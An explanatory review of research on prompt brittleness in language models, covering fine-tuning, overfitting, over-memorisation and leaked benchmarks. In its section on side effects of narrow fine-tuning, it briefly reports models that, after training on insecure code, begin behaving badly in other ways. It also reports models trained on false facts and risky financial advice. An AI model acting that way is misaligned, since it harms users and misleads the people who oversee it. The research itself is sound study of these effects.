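A typo can disrupt the form of a reply without changing the model's choice. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), GPT-4.1 Nano began several answers with "Likely a typo..." even though the prompt asked only for a choice of options. A program that expected a letter at the start could have marked these replies wrong. Brittlebench reports a more extreme case, in which word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 37.2% to 0.9%. This happened mainly because the model copied the broken words into its code. For instance, it wrote "return numbe r", which won't run even if the logic is sound.

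Models might copy a question's casing in the same way. If a model answers a lowercase question with "judith", a case-sensitive grading program would mark the correct answer wrong. Tests of lowercased names should therefore ignore case when comparing replies.

Even with better scoring, some answers still flip between right and wrong when the template changes. Hua and colleagues had three people judge one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the template changed whether GPT-4.1 mini answered correctly on six of the 50 questions, or 12%. The figure was 27% across all six benchmarks and 48% on GPQA.

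Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence that templates have minimal impact, which is fair for average scores, since they barely moved. But for someone who asks one question once, a 12% chance that correctness depends on the template is substantial. That figure comes from comparing 12 templates, which give an answer many more chances to change than two would, so it is not the flip rate for a single change. It also doesn't measure sensitivity to spelling, because the SimpleQA templates only added a sentence before the question, such as an instruction to answer thoughtfully, and left the question itself unchanged.

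The objection about scoring is strong against claims that stray punctuation makes models lose 20 or more points, but it has little force against a specific false answer that a user has read and checked. Scoring can't explain a flip like the one in the sitcom example, where the two replies name different characters.

### Replacing a name with another name

An earlier experiment changed the names themselves. *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning* (Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues, 2023) tested two models that are now very old, Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Each prompt contained five solved examples followed by a new problem. The researchers replaced the first names in the examples, the problem or both with names from a list of 4,250.

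The names did not affect the correct answers. Flan-T5-XL wrongly answered 40 when asked how many loaves a bakery sold in the afternoon, but correctly answered 10 after the researchers changed the male names in the examples to Douglas. With the best and worst replacement names, the change in accuracy on the reasoning tests ranged from −2.7 to +8.0 points. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, accuracy changed by less than one point.

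The 8.0-point gain probably overstates the influence of any particular name. It came from a majority vote among the answers produced with the ten best names, and voting can improve accuracy by itself. On the same task, even the worst name raised the score 2.6 points above the original. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from repeating one name throughout the prompt, whichever name it was.

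Replacing "Jason" with "Douglas" is a larger change than lowercasing "Marin Hinkle", because it changes which person the name refers to. The test was also easier in one respect, because the people were characters in short puzzles and the model did not need to recall anything about them. If the questions had been about real people, a new name would usually have changed the correct answer.

Goodarzi and colleagues tested whether a name's frequency, its number of tokens, or the probability the model assigned to the whole prompt explained why some names worked better than others. None did, and the best and worst names varied from task to task. At least in these two models, names with more tokens did not reliably lead to worse answers.

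## Does fine-tuning make a model brittle, and does overfitting make it worse?

Most tests of brittleness compare finished models that differ in size, data and training, so they can't isolate the effect of any one of these. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, researchers have to test the same model before and after it. Several studies have done this, with conflicting results. Measuring the effect of overfitting requires copies of one model that went through the same fine-tuning for different lengths of time. Far fewer studies have made this comparison, and the main one uses arithmetic problems, not questions about people.

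### Base models and chat models

Chat models handle prompts split into unusual tokens well, and Zheng and colleagues also looked for the stage of training at which this tolerance appears. They tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, two model families whose developers have released a copy from each stage: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example replies, the model after further training on which of two replies people prefer, and the finished chat model. They split each prompt into single characters and examined the replies.

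The base models wrote near-gibberish. At most 32% of their words were among the 10,000 most common in English, and one model answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came in the first stage of fine-tuning, which trained the models on example replies.

The researchers then fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.2 1B, in several ways to find out which part of the process mattered. After ordinary fine-tuning, 79% of the words it wrote were common English words. Without the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, the figure was 7%. When they kept the markers but replaced the real instructions and replies with ordinary text cut in two, it was 18%. A plain template with the words "Question" and "Answer" worked about as well as the usual chat markers. The model apparently needs to learn that a reply is a separate text from the message before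 it.

A base model given text that seems full of misspellings will write more of them, because the text would probably continue that way. A chat model has learned to answer in clean prose however the user writes. This difference may partly explain the "france" example, in which the base model Mistral-7B went on to write a new question that also had "france" in lowercase. Lowercase names are common in casual writing, so a base model might also predict the less careful answers that go with it, although nobody seems to have tested this with names.

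These results concern writing quality, not factual accuracy. The base version of Llama 3.1 also identified oddly split words almost as well as the chat version. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the models responded to a strange prompt more than their ability to interpret it.

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, reached the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning for chat. They gave the base and chat versions of Llama 2 three tasks: judging whether a review is positive (SST-2), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Each input also had an altered version, made by programs that search for small letter or word changes that make a model fail. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

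| Llama 2 model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.14 | 9.90 | 4.70 |
| 7B chat | 22.11 | 34.46 | 17.66 |
| 13B base | 18.78 | 37.51 | 6.80 |
| 13B chat | 41.55 | 32.63 | 31.40 |

The chat version lost more than the base version in five of the six comparisons, often by a wide margin. Further fine-tuning on mathematics or programming increased the loss in 17 of 24 comparisons across both sizes, both versions and all three tasks. But it sometimes reduced the loss sharply. For example, fine-tuning the 13B base model on mathematics cut its loss on QQP from 37.51 points to 6.76.

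A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy, because a model that starts low has little to lose. The 7B base model may have lost only 0.14 points on reviews because it was robust, or because it was already close to guessing on the unaltered reviews. Base models often fail at tasks like these when the prompt contains no solved examples, since they haven't learned to reply with a label. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2025), for instance, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% on MNLI without examples and 64.9% with them.

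Asante and colleagues' compression results raise the same suspicion. When they compressed the 13B base model heavily with one method, its accuracy loss fell from 18.78 points to slightly below zero on SST-2 and from 37.51 to 2.01 on QQP, though it rose on MNLI. They give a mathematical reason why compression could make a model more robust. A simpler possibility is that compression damaged the model, leaving it with less accuracy to lose.

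They attribute the chat models' larger losses to instruction training, which they say makes the models comply with the attack. This explanation is unconvincing for most of these inputs, because a review with a few altered words contains no instruction to obey. The attacks are also a much harsher test than lowercasing a name, because the programs that generate them keep only changes likely to cause an error.

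The two studies can both be right because they tested different things. Zheng and colleagues changed how the computer split the text without changing any letters, and they evaluated free-form writing. Asante and colleagues changed the letters and words themselves, choosing changes meant to cause errors, and scored labels. Lowercasing a name alters the characters, as in the second study, but is harmless to a human reader, as in the first. Neither study is therefore a good guide to how base and chat models compare on a lowercased name.

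### Fine-tuning on a single task

If fine-tuning ties a model to the prompts it saw in training, the effect should be easiest to find when every training example uses the same instruction. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested this with a search task in which models decide whether a passage answers a query. Choi fine-tuned each model on 10,000 query-passage pairs with one fixed instruction, then tested it with paraphrases of that instruction.

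Sensitivity, S, is the standard deviation of the model's score across the paraphrases, and the effect of fine-tuning is

ΔS = S(after) − S(before)

Suppose a model scores 60, 65 and 70 under three paraphrases, a standard deviation of 5. If it scores 68, 70 and 72 after fine-tuning, the standard deviation is 2, so sensitivity has fallen by 60%.

That is about what happened to the smaller models. Fine-tuning cut the sensitivity of Qwen3 1.7B and 4B by 54% to 71%, even though it used only one instruction. Qwen3 8B was much less sensitive to begin with, and its sensitivity did not clearly change. Its result depended on which instruction Choi used in training, and the difference had the same direction in all three training runs. Gemma 2 9B showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically reliable, and Mistral 7B did not show this pattern.

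This is good evidence against the idea that training on one prompt makes a model brittle to all others. But the paraphrases changed only the instruction, not the query or passage, so they didn't test changes like lowercasing a name in the query. Choi also didn't compare short and long fine-tuning, so the results don't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of overfitting.

The result again depended on the scoring method. On a second task, matching products to searches, fine-tuning appeared to make Qwen3 8B more sensitive when the model wrote its answer freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. The models wrote a valid label more than 99.8% of the time, so the usual explanation, that the scoring program missed some answers, is unlikely to explain the difference.

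An older experiment with chess suggests that fine-tuning can remove a model's sensitivity to the wording of a prompt but not to its layout. In 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5 the moves of a game so far and asked for the next one. The model made illegal moves between about 5% and just over 25% of the time, depending on the prompt's wording and layout. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy on each kind of prompt. Copies that received the whole game as a block of standard chess notation performed about equally well, whatever their instructions. Copies that received each move as a separate chat message still made more illegal moves than the others.

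One likely reason is that GPT-3.5 was originally trained on many games in standard notation and few laid out as a conversation, just as models are trained on text that contains "Marin Hinkle" far more often than "marin hinkle". But each copy was fine-tuned and tested on the same layout, so the experiment shows how much skill a layout brings out, not how a fine-tuned model performs on a layout it wasn't trained on. Commenters pointed out that more training data might have closed the gap.

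### Training on the same examples for longer

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing overfitting in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions from the MetaMathQA dataset. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then compared the model saved after three epochs (passes through the training set) with the one saved after ten.

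On the arithmetic test GSM8K, the two copies were about equally accurate, at 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten. They differed greatly in perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a given text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(t))

Here n is the number of tokens in the text and p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. If it gives three tokens a probability of 0.9 and a fourth only 0.001, the perplexity is about 6, so a few very unexpected tokens can raise perplexity a lot. On the reference solutions to the test problems, the ten-epoch copy's perplexity was about 4.5 times the three-epoch copy's.

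Ruan and colleagues explain the combination of steady accuracy and rising perplexity by how fine-tuning adjusts a model's scores. At each position in a training solution, the slope of the training error with respect to the score of token j is

p(j) − 1 if j is the token in the training solution, and p(j) if it is any other token

To reduce the loss, training raises the score of the token in the solution and lowers the scores of all the others, including tokens that would have been just as correct. If the solution says "48 / 2 = 24", training also makes "half of 48 is 24" less likely. After many epochs, the model assigns high probability to one way of working and low probability to the rest. Its final number can still be right, and accuracy measures only that number. The reference solution often works through the problem differently, so its perplexity rises.

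The researchers call this state over-memorisation. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which accuracy on new examples also falls. The ten-epoch copy had clearly memorised more of its training data than the three-epoch copy. Given a random pair of one training problem and one unseen problem, the researchers could use the model's error on each to identify the training problem about 72% of the time with the ten-epoch copy and 59% with the three-epoch copy, where chance is 50%.

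Models reach this state easily. A learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times smaller only delayed it, and after 20 epochs perplexity had risen to 16 while accuracy was still above 70%. On programming problems, perplexity rose from 1.82 to 4.08 between the second and tenth epochs, while accuracy rose from 47% to 51%. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family over-memorised more than smaller ones. A developer who watches only accuracy would miss the problem and would tend to choose a copy of the model saved later in training.

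To test robustness, Ruan and colleagues added one of four friendly but empty openings to each GSM8K problem. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Added opening | Three epochs | Ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| "First, let's tackle this…" | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| "Today, we'll work through…" | 72.0 | 70.3 |
| "We understand the problem…" | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| "That's a great question!…" | 73.6 | 72.5 |
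| Average of the four | 74.1 | 72.4 |

The three-epoch copy lost 1.5 points on average and the ten-epoch copy lost 4.0. Since GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, this is a net loss of about 20 correct answers against about 53. The direction is what someone who blames brittleness on overfitting would expect, but the difference is small. The standard error of a single score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.76 × 0.24/1319) ≈ 0.012

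or about 1.2 points. The copies' average scores with an added opening differ by only 1.7 points. Part of the gap between the two losses also comes from the ten-epoch copy's higher starting score, and that 0.8-point lead could itself be noise.

The ten-epoch copy did worse with all four openings, which supports the study. But the four results aren't independent, because the same two copies answered the same problems each time. Both copies also come from a single training run, and another run could give a different gap. Comparing flip rates would also be more precise than comparing net losses.

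The placement of the openings also matters. The researchers put them after the problem and chose phrases that a model might write at the start of its own solution. If a model has memorised how solutions begin, an unfamiliar first sentence directly disrupts what it memorised, whereas a lowercased name changes the question. Over-memorising solutions could well make a model sensitive to unfamiliar openings but not to lowercased names.

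The other evidence of harm comes from six sets of mathematics and science questions that were less like the training data, where average accuracy was 60.2% after three epochs and 58.1% after ten. About half of this drop comes from one set, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so both copies were probably failing to give their answers in the expected form. Without that set, the averages are 68.6% and 67.4%, and the ten-epoch copy did better on one of the other five sets.

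This is weak evidence that longer fine-tuning makes a model slightly more brittle, and it comes from arithmetic. Solving a word problem depends on a procedure that the model can carry out in several ways, whereas naming a sitcom character depends on recalling a single stored fact. No published study seems to compare shorter and longer fine-tuning under typos or changed casing, let alone with people's names.

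### Does greater confidence protect an overfit model?

Ruan and colleagues also found that over-memorisation made the model overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident it was and how often it was right, rose from 0.145 after three epochs to 0.204 after ten. By then, the model was more than 90% confident in most of its answers.

Although answers with large margins rarely flip, long fine-tuning can increase the margins without making a model less brittle, because it can also increase the shift that lowercasing causes. In the earlier illustration, the correct token led by 0.3 with the name capitalised and trailed by 0.1 with the name in lowercase. Suppose overfitting triples every score. The correct token now leads by 0.9 and trails by 0.3. The shift has also tripled, so greedy decoding flips in the same place. Only the confidence changes, as the probability of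 the wrong answer after lowercasing rises from 52.5% to about 57%.

Making a model more confident in this uniform way would therefore not change its flip rate under greedy decoding. Overfitting can affect brittleness only if it changes the scores unevenly, and experiments with extreme overfitting show that this can happen.

Carlsson and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on just 2,000 short passages of fiction for 20 epochs, until the models made almost no errors on them, a process they call hyperfitting. Llama 3.1 8B became much worse by the usual measure, with its perplexity on other texts rising from about 13 to 103, but its writing improved. Readers compared 256-token texts, each part human-written and part model-written, with the human originals. They liked Llama's texts at least as well as the originals 26% of the time before hyperfitting and 43% of the time after. For the much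 smaller TinyLlama, the figure rose from 5% to 34%.

Much of the gain came from reducing repetition, since base models often get stuck in loops under greedy decoding. In one example, the original TinyLlama repeated "He had to tell her he was going to be a dad" until it reached the length limit, while the hyperfitted version went on to describe a wedding. The hyperfitted models rarely copied their training passages, and their writing was about as good when they were blocked from reproducing long stretches of those passages.

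So extreme overfitting doesn't always make a model worse at everything, which is a fair objection to using "overfit" to mean "bad". But the readers were judging prose, not facts, and the hyperfitted model still made up facts, as the original did. In one sample, about the American senator John Breckinridge, the original Llama correctly wrote that the Twelfth Amendment was ratified in 1804, but then wrote that Breckinridge served in the War of 1812, six years after his death. The hyperfitted version's text was smoother but falsely stated that Delaware completed the ratification in December 1805.

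Hyperfitting also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge. With five solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.6% to 60.2%, and its chat version fell from 68.9% to 64.4%. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter models lost only about one percentage point. The training passages were fiction, so the lower accuracy on unrelated facts seems to be a side effect. The experiment didn't test surface changes to prompts.

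Carlsson and colleagues also report that hyperfitting made the models much more confident. Llama's average probability for its top token, for example, rose from 48% to 74%. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether hyperfitting does anything beyond raising confidence. They hyperfitted TinyLlama for 260 epochs, then lowered the original model's temperature to about 0.59, which made it equally confident. Lowering the temperature divides every score by the same number, so it can't change which token scores highest. As expected, the original model kept repeating itself. About 40% of the tokens in its texts were distinct, compared with 68% for the hyperfitted model.

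The hyperfitted model must therefore have been choosing different tokens, and it did so at 43% of steps. In a separate count, about 13% of the tokens it chose had ranked below tenth in the original model. Some of this reordering is arbitrary. When Carlsson and colleagues hyperfitted Llama on the same passages in a different order, the resulting models had different top tokens roughly 30% of the time.

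If overfitting can rearrange the top tokens this much, it could also shrink or reverse the margin of a fact that the model had learned only moderately well. With a smaller margin, the model still answers correctly when the name is capitalised, but lowercasing the name can flip the answer more easily. A reversed margin is a loss of accuracy rather than brittleness, because the model answers wrongly even when the name is capitalised. Neither experiment measured how often each happens.

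Li and colleagues traced most of the change to the model's last layer, and fine-tuning only the final five layers had much the same effect. Models assemble names from their tokens in the early layers, so this kind of overfitting may leave a model able to recognise "marin hinkle" but disrupt its choice between Judith and some other character. That would make a confident invented answer more likely than "I don't know", but this is a guess based on results from a small model trained on stories.

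### Side effects on unrelated prompts

Narrow fine-tuning can also affect how a model processes text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They had trained 20 of these themselves, each on documents that presented false facts about one subject, such as baking cakes. The other 13 came from earlier studies and included models trained on risky financial advice. Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original on ordinary web text and subtracted the internal vectors at the first few tokens:

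δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They averaged this difference over 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, then translated the average into words. Even so, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject. For one of the baking models, the top words included "Culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's vectors as it answered a request for a joke, the model began writing about cake baking.

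An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even after 50 exchanges. Fine-tuning therefore left a strong trace inside the models that mostly didn't show in their ordinary answers.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, since a constant push towards one subject helps a model predict training examples that are all about that subject. To test this, they removed the push by replacing that part of the fine-tuned model's vectors with the corresponding part of the original's. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning data less well. Two of them, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, predicted unrelated text better, as would be expected if the push came from overfitting. Gemma 3 1B predicted unrelated text less well, perhaps because fine-tuning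 had changed the model so much that parts from the original were no longer compatible with it.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. With two ordinary texts for every training document, the push had almost no effect on what the models wrote. In Llama 3.2 1B, one ordinary text for every ten documents was enough, but the model learned the intended facts less well. This loss was smaller in the other two models.

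This may be what happened to the developer in the first section whose Mistral model inserted values from its training examples into unrelated answers. The trace can't by itself explain why "Marin Hinkle" and "marin hinkle" get different answers, because it adds the same constant push to both. It could make a flip more likely by raising a wrong answer's score and so reducing the margin, especially if the fine-tuning data contained similar-looking answers. Minder and colleagues didn't study whether this happens.

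Some side effects appear only late in fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that learn to write insecure code and then begin to behave badly in other ways, saving a copy every five steps during a 40-step run. In five of the seven runs that produced the wider misbehaviour, stopping earlier would have avoided it entirely while keeping at least 90% of the final skill at the task. Much of the forgetting that Gekhman and colleagues found also happened late in fine-tuning.

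Both results make it plausible that sensitivity to spelling or casing could also grow late in a long fine-tuning run. They also show that "too much training" can mean different things. The 40 steps covered the data only once, whereas Ruan and colleagues' later copy had trained on each of its problems ten times.

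## Does a brittle answer show that a model was overfit?

People who blame overfitting for a flipped answer reason roughly that an overfit model depends on the exact form of its training text. Lowercasing a name changes a question's form but not its meaning, so if the answer changes, they conclude that the model depended on the form and must be overfit.

A brittle answer alone doesn't show that a model was overfit, because well-fitted models are also somewhat sensitive to how a question is written. When Ruan and colleagues added a harmless sentence to arithmetic problems, the copy with less training also lost accuracy, though less than the copy with more training. A changed answer is evidence of overfitting only to the extent that overfit models change their answers more often than well-fitted ones, and several other causes can produce the same change.

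### Other causes of a flipped answer

Besides overfitting, the most likely explanation for a brittle answer is that the model learned the fact only weakly in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, so the margin was already small before fine-tuning. A researcher can check this by showing the base model a few solved examples so that it knows how to reply, then asking it the same question in both casings. If the base model's answer also changes, fine-tuning didn't cause the change. If only the chat model's answer changes, fine-tuning probably caused it, though not necessarily through overfitting.

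This was the main disagreement in phil111's discussion of Mistral Small. The new version mixed up sitcom casts, but it correctly named the Thorne–Żytkow object, a hypothetical result of a neutron star merging with a red supergiant, which the old version had called a collapsar. phil111 called the lost knowledge overfitting. Another user replied that the developers' filters had probably removed popular culture from the training text, and considered this a completely different fault. Either fault would produce the same wrong answers. A third user wanted to compare the base models, but the old version had no open one.

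A small model has less room for facts, so more of the facts it has learned should have a small margin. Testing a larger model from the same family, with the same training data, would show whether size causes the brittleness. Size can't explain every gap in knowledge, though. Qwen2 72B scored 85.9 on phil111's test of popular knowledge, while the newer Qwen2.5 72B, with the same number of parameters, scored 68.4.

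Hobbyists often run compressed copies of models, which store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software rounds the weights, which slightly shifts every score the model computes. Asking the same pair of questions with the uncompressed weights shows whether the rounding caused the flip. Asante and colleagues' mixed results for compressed models suggest that the direction of the effect is hard to predict. phil111 found that a full-precision copy of Mistral Small on a public website made up more than the 4-bit copy at home, and attributed this to the website's higher temperature.

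An error in the chat template, the set of markers placed around each message, can also cause a brittle answer. If the software uses the wrong template or leaves out a part, the model receives a prompt format it rarely or never saw in fine-tuning. A Mistral AI employee offered this as a partial explanation of phil111's results, saying that the new Mistral Small had learned to follow system prompts and was therefore more sensitive to a missing one. To check for this, a developer can print the exact tokens that reach the model, compare them with the official template, correct any errors, and ask both questions again.

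Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A hosted model processes many users' prompts together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can decide between two tokens with almost equal scores. (One user in the Mistral discussion also blamed the random seed, which has no effect under greedy decoding.)

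The remedy is to send each version of the question perhaps 20 times. If "Marin Hinkle" gets the right answer every time and "marin hinkle" never does, chance isn't a plausible explanation. If the two versions get 12 and 9 right answers, the casing may have had no effect.

Several of these causes can act together. A small or compressed model can also be overfit, and overfitting may cause a flip by shrinking the margin of a weakly learned fact. Each test therefore shows whether one cause contributed to the flip. If the flip persists through all the tests, that still shows only that something in the fine-tuning mattered.

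### Overfitting to training examples and to public tests

The word "overfit" also covers two faults that researchers detect in different ways. They check whether a model has overfitted its fine-tuning data by comparing its performance on the training examples and on similar examples it hasn't seen. Accuracy alone may not reveal this kind of overfitting. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 300 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and the model's perplexity on the remaining questions rose from 4.5 after two epochs to 40.5 after ten. Its accuracy went from 21.6% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing among four options.

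Benchmark overfitting shows up as a gap between a model's score on a public test and its score on new questions of the same difficulty. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) divides benchmark overfitting into two practices. In "benchleaking", the test questions enter the training data. In "benchmaxxing", developers tune a model towards a test without using its questions, for example by using similar questions or the same answer format. The complaints about Mistral Small and InternLM3 mostly describe benchmaxxing.

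A model can have either fault without the other. A hobbyist who trains a model too long on 500 private examples won't raise its score on any public test. Exams such as MMLU don't ask about sitcom casts, so benchmark overfitting could affect a question about Marin Hinkle only indirectly, for example if developers cut popular culture from the training text to make room for exam subjects.

### New questions in place of old ones

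Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for benchmark overfitting with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In timed trials, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old, so the new set was probably no harder.

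Models scored up to about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families dropped, while the leading models of the time, including those from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, dropped little or not at all. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more (r² = 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned to do arithmetic even though memorisation had inflated its score.

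GSM1k is good evidence about benchmark overfitting but not about brittleness, because its problems have new meanings and new answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a surface change. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the upper end of the scores on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that test questions had leaked into the training data, and concluded that the models were imitating solutions from training instead of reasoning. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

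Many of these drops may be due to chance. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so the 95% interval extends about 8 points in each direction. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each of the 25 models separately. Three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 did not differ significantly. Combining one model from each of seven families gave weak evidence of a real decline, with a p-value of 0.047 for the largest model in each family and 0.078 for the smallest.

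The new problems also seem to have been harder. In one template, the original problem had 62 toys, but the new versions had between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's accuracy fell by 5.9 points across all the templates. If the other templates had a similar mismatch, arithmetic slips could explain most of that drop.

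Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. They compared each model's answer to every new version of a question with its answer to the original, which makes a real difference easier to detect. Eight of the 20 models changed significantly. The new versions contained larger numbers overall, and four of the eight changes were no longer significant after the researchers accounted for this. Only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, had changes that the researchers could attribute to nothing but patterns learned in training. The other models could still have had small drops that 100 original problems were too few to reveal.

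Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger losses, up to 65%, when they added a clause that looked relevant but was not supposed to affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which tested frontier models in 2026, found a far smaller effect after excluding problems in which the added clause could reasonably change the calculation and so was arguably not a surface change.

### The same questions in other words

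In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) reworded benchmark questions without changing their meaning. In their method, C-BOD, one language model rephrases the questions but not the answer options, and the model under test answers both the original and the rephrased questions. They applied it to the 14,079 test questions of MMLU, rephrased once by Claude 3.5 Haiku and once by a DeepSeek model.

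C-BOD counts b, the number of questions that a model answers correctly only in the original wording, and c, the number that it answers correctly only in the new wording. McNemar's test combines them:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the wording made no difference, b and c would be about equal and the result would be near zero. It would exceed 3.84 by chance less than 5% of the time. If it does exceed 3.84 and b is larger than c, C-BOD labels the model overfit. The table gives some of the results for Claude's rewording.

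| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, reworded (%) | Net loss (questions) | Share of correct answers lost (%) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.56 | 88.35 | 310 | 2.44 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.96 | 72.37 | 364 | 3.46 | Yes |
| Qwen-4B | 66.97 | 64.27 | 381 | 4.04 | Yes |
| Llama-3B | 56.12 | 55.49 | 89 | 1.13 | No |
| Llama-8B | 45.93 | 45.21 | 102 | 1.58 | Yes |
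| Llama-1B | 28.11 | 28.09 | 3 | 0.08 | No |

The 27 open models lost an average of 2.15% of their correct answers. Losses were significant for 22 of them and for all five GPT models. Larger and more accurate models tended to lose more, which Cohen-Inger and colleagues take as a sign that high scores depend partly on the familiar wording of the test.

Part of that trend has a simpler explanation. Llama-1B scored 28% on a test where guessing scores 25%, so its score had almost no room to fall. McNemar's test can show that a loss is unlikely to be chance, but not what caused it. With 14,079 questions, even Llama-8B's loss of 0.7 points was enough for the label.

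The overfit label also depends on which model did the rewording. Qwen3-14B was labeled overfit on Claude's version, where it had a net loss of 139 questions, but not on DeepSeek's, where the net loss was 17. If the test measured only the model's dependence on MMLU's original wording, two faithful rewordings should give similar results.

Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning. One of the paper's examples turns "7 divided by the reciprocal of the larger integer" into "seven divided by the larger integer", which is a different calculation. The researchers used another model to check every rewording, corrected the 1% to 2% that it flagged, and audited about a fifth of the MMLU questions by hand. But the average net loss was only about 200 questions, or 1.4% of the test, so a small number of remaining errors could account for much of it. The published table also has errors. It lists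 Gemma-4B's loss as 12 percentage points in one column and as 222 questions, or 1.6 points, in the next.

C-BOD would be much more convincing with a control that used the same program to reword unpublished questions of equal difficulty. If the models' accuracy fell just as much on those questions, the rewording itself would explain the drop on MMLU. If it fell less, familiarity with MMLU would be the better explanation.

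Fine-tuned models don't always lose accuracy when the wording changes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models trained to compare research ideas, and paraphrasing the ideas didn't significantly change any model's accuracy. However, two of the models strongly favoured longer ideas, so a model that is stable under rewording can still depend on other superficial features.

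### Direct signs of leaked tests

Some of the newest evidence of benchmark overfitting comes from models reciting test questions, rather than from a drop in score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next test questions in order, with their answers, and copied the misspelling "examble" from one of them. It reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval programming problems and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and none.

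The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorised.

The researchers also repeated an earlier test called MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. One kind of alteration requires lowercase filenames. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% and 62.5%. Overfitting is a plausible cause of these large drops. But the alterations aren't surface changes, because they change what counts as a correct solution, and the altered tasks may be harder.

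None of this evidence covers the recall of facts about people. No base model in the study reproduced more than 0.3% of TriviaQA, the test of factual knowledge, although a model may have seen questions it can't recite. The researchers also didn't check whether changing the casing of a memorised question makes ERNIE fail it.

### An experiment with early and late checkpoints

A direct test would fine-tune one base model on questions and answers and save two checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training), one early and one late. These could come from the third and tenth epochs, as Ruan and colleagues' did. Perplexity on unseen answers would confirm that the late checkpoint had over-memorised. A third copy, trained for as many steps as the late one but on fresh examples throughout, would separate the effect of repeating examples from that of training for longer.

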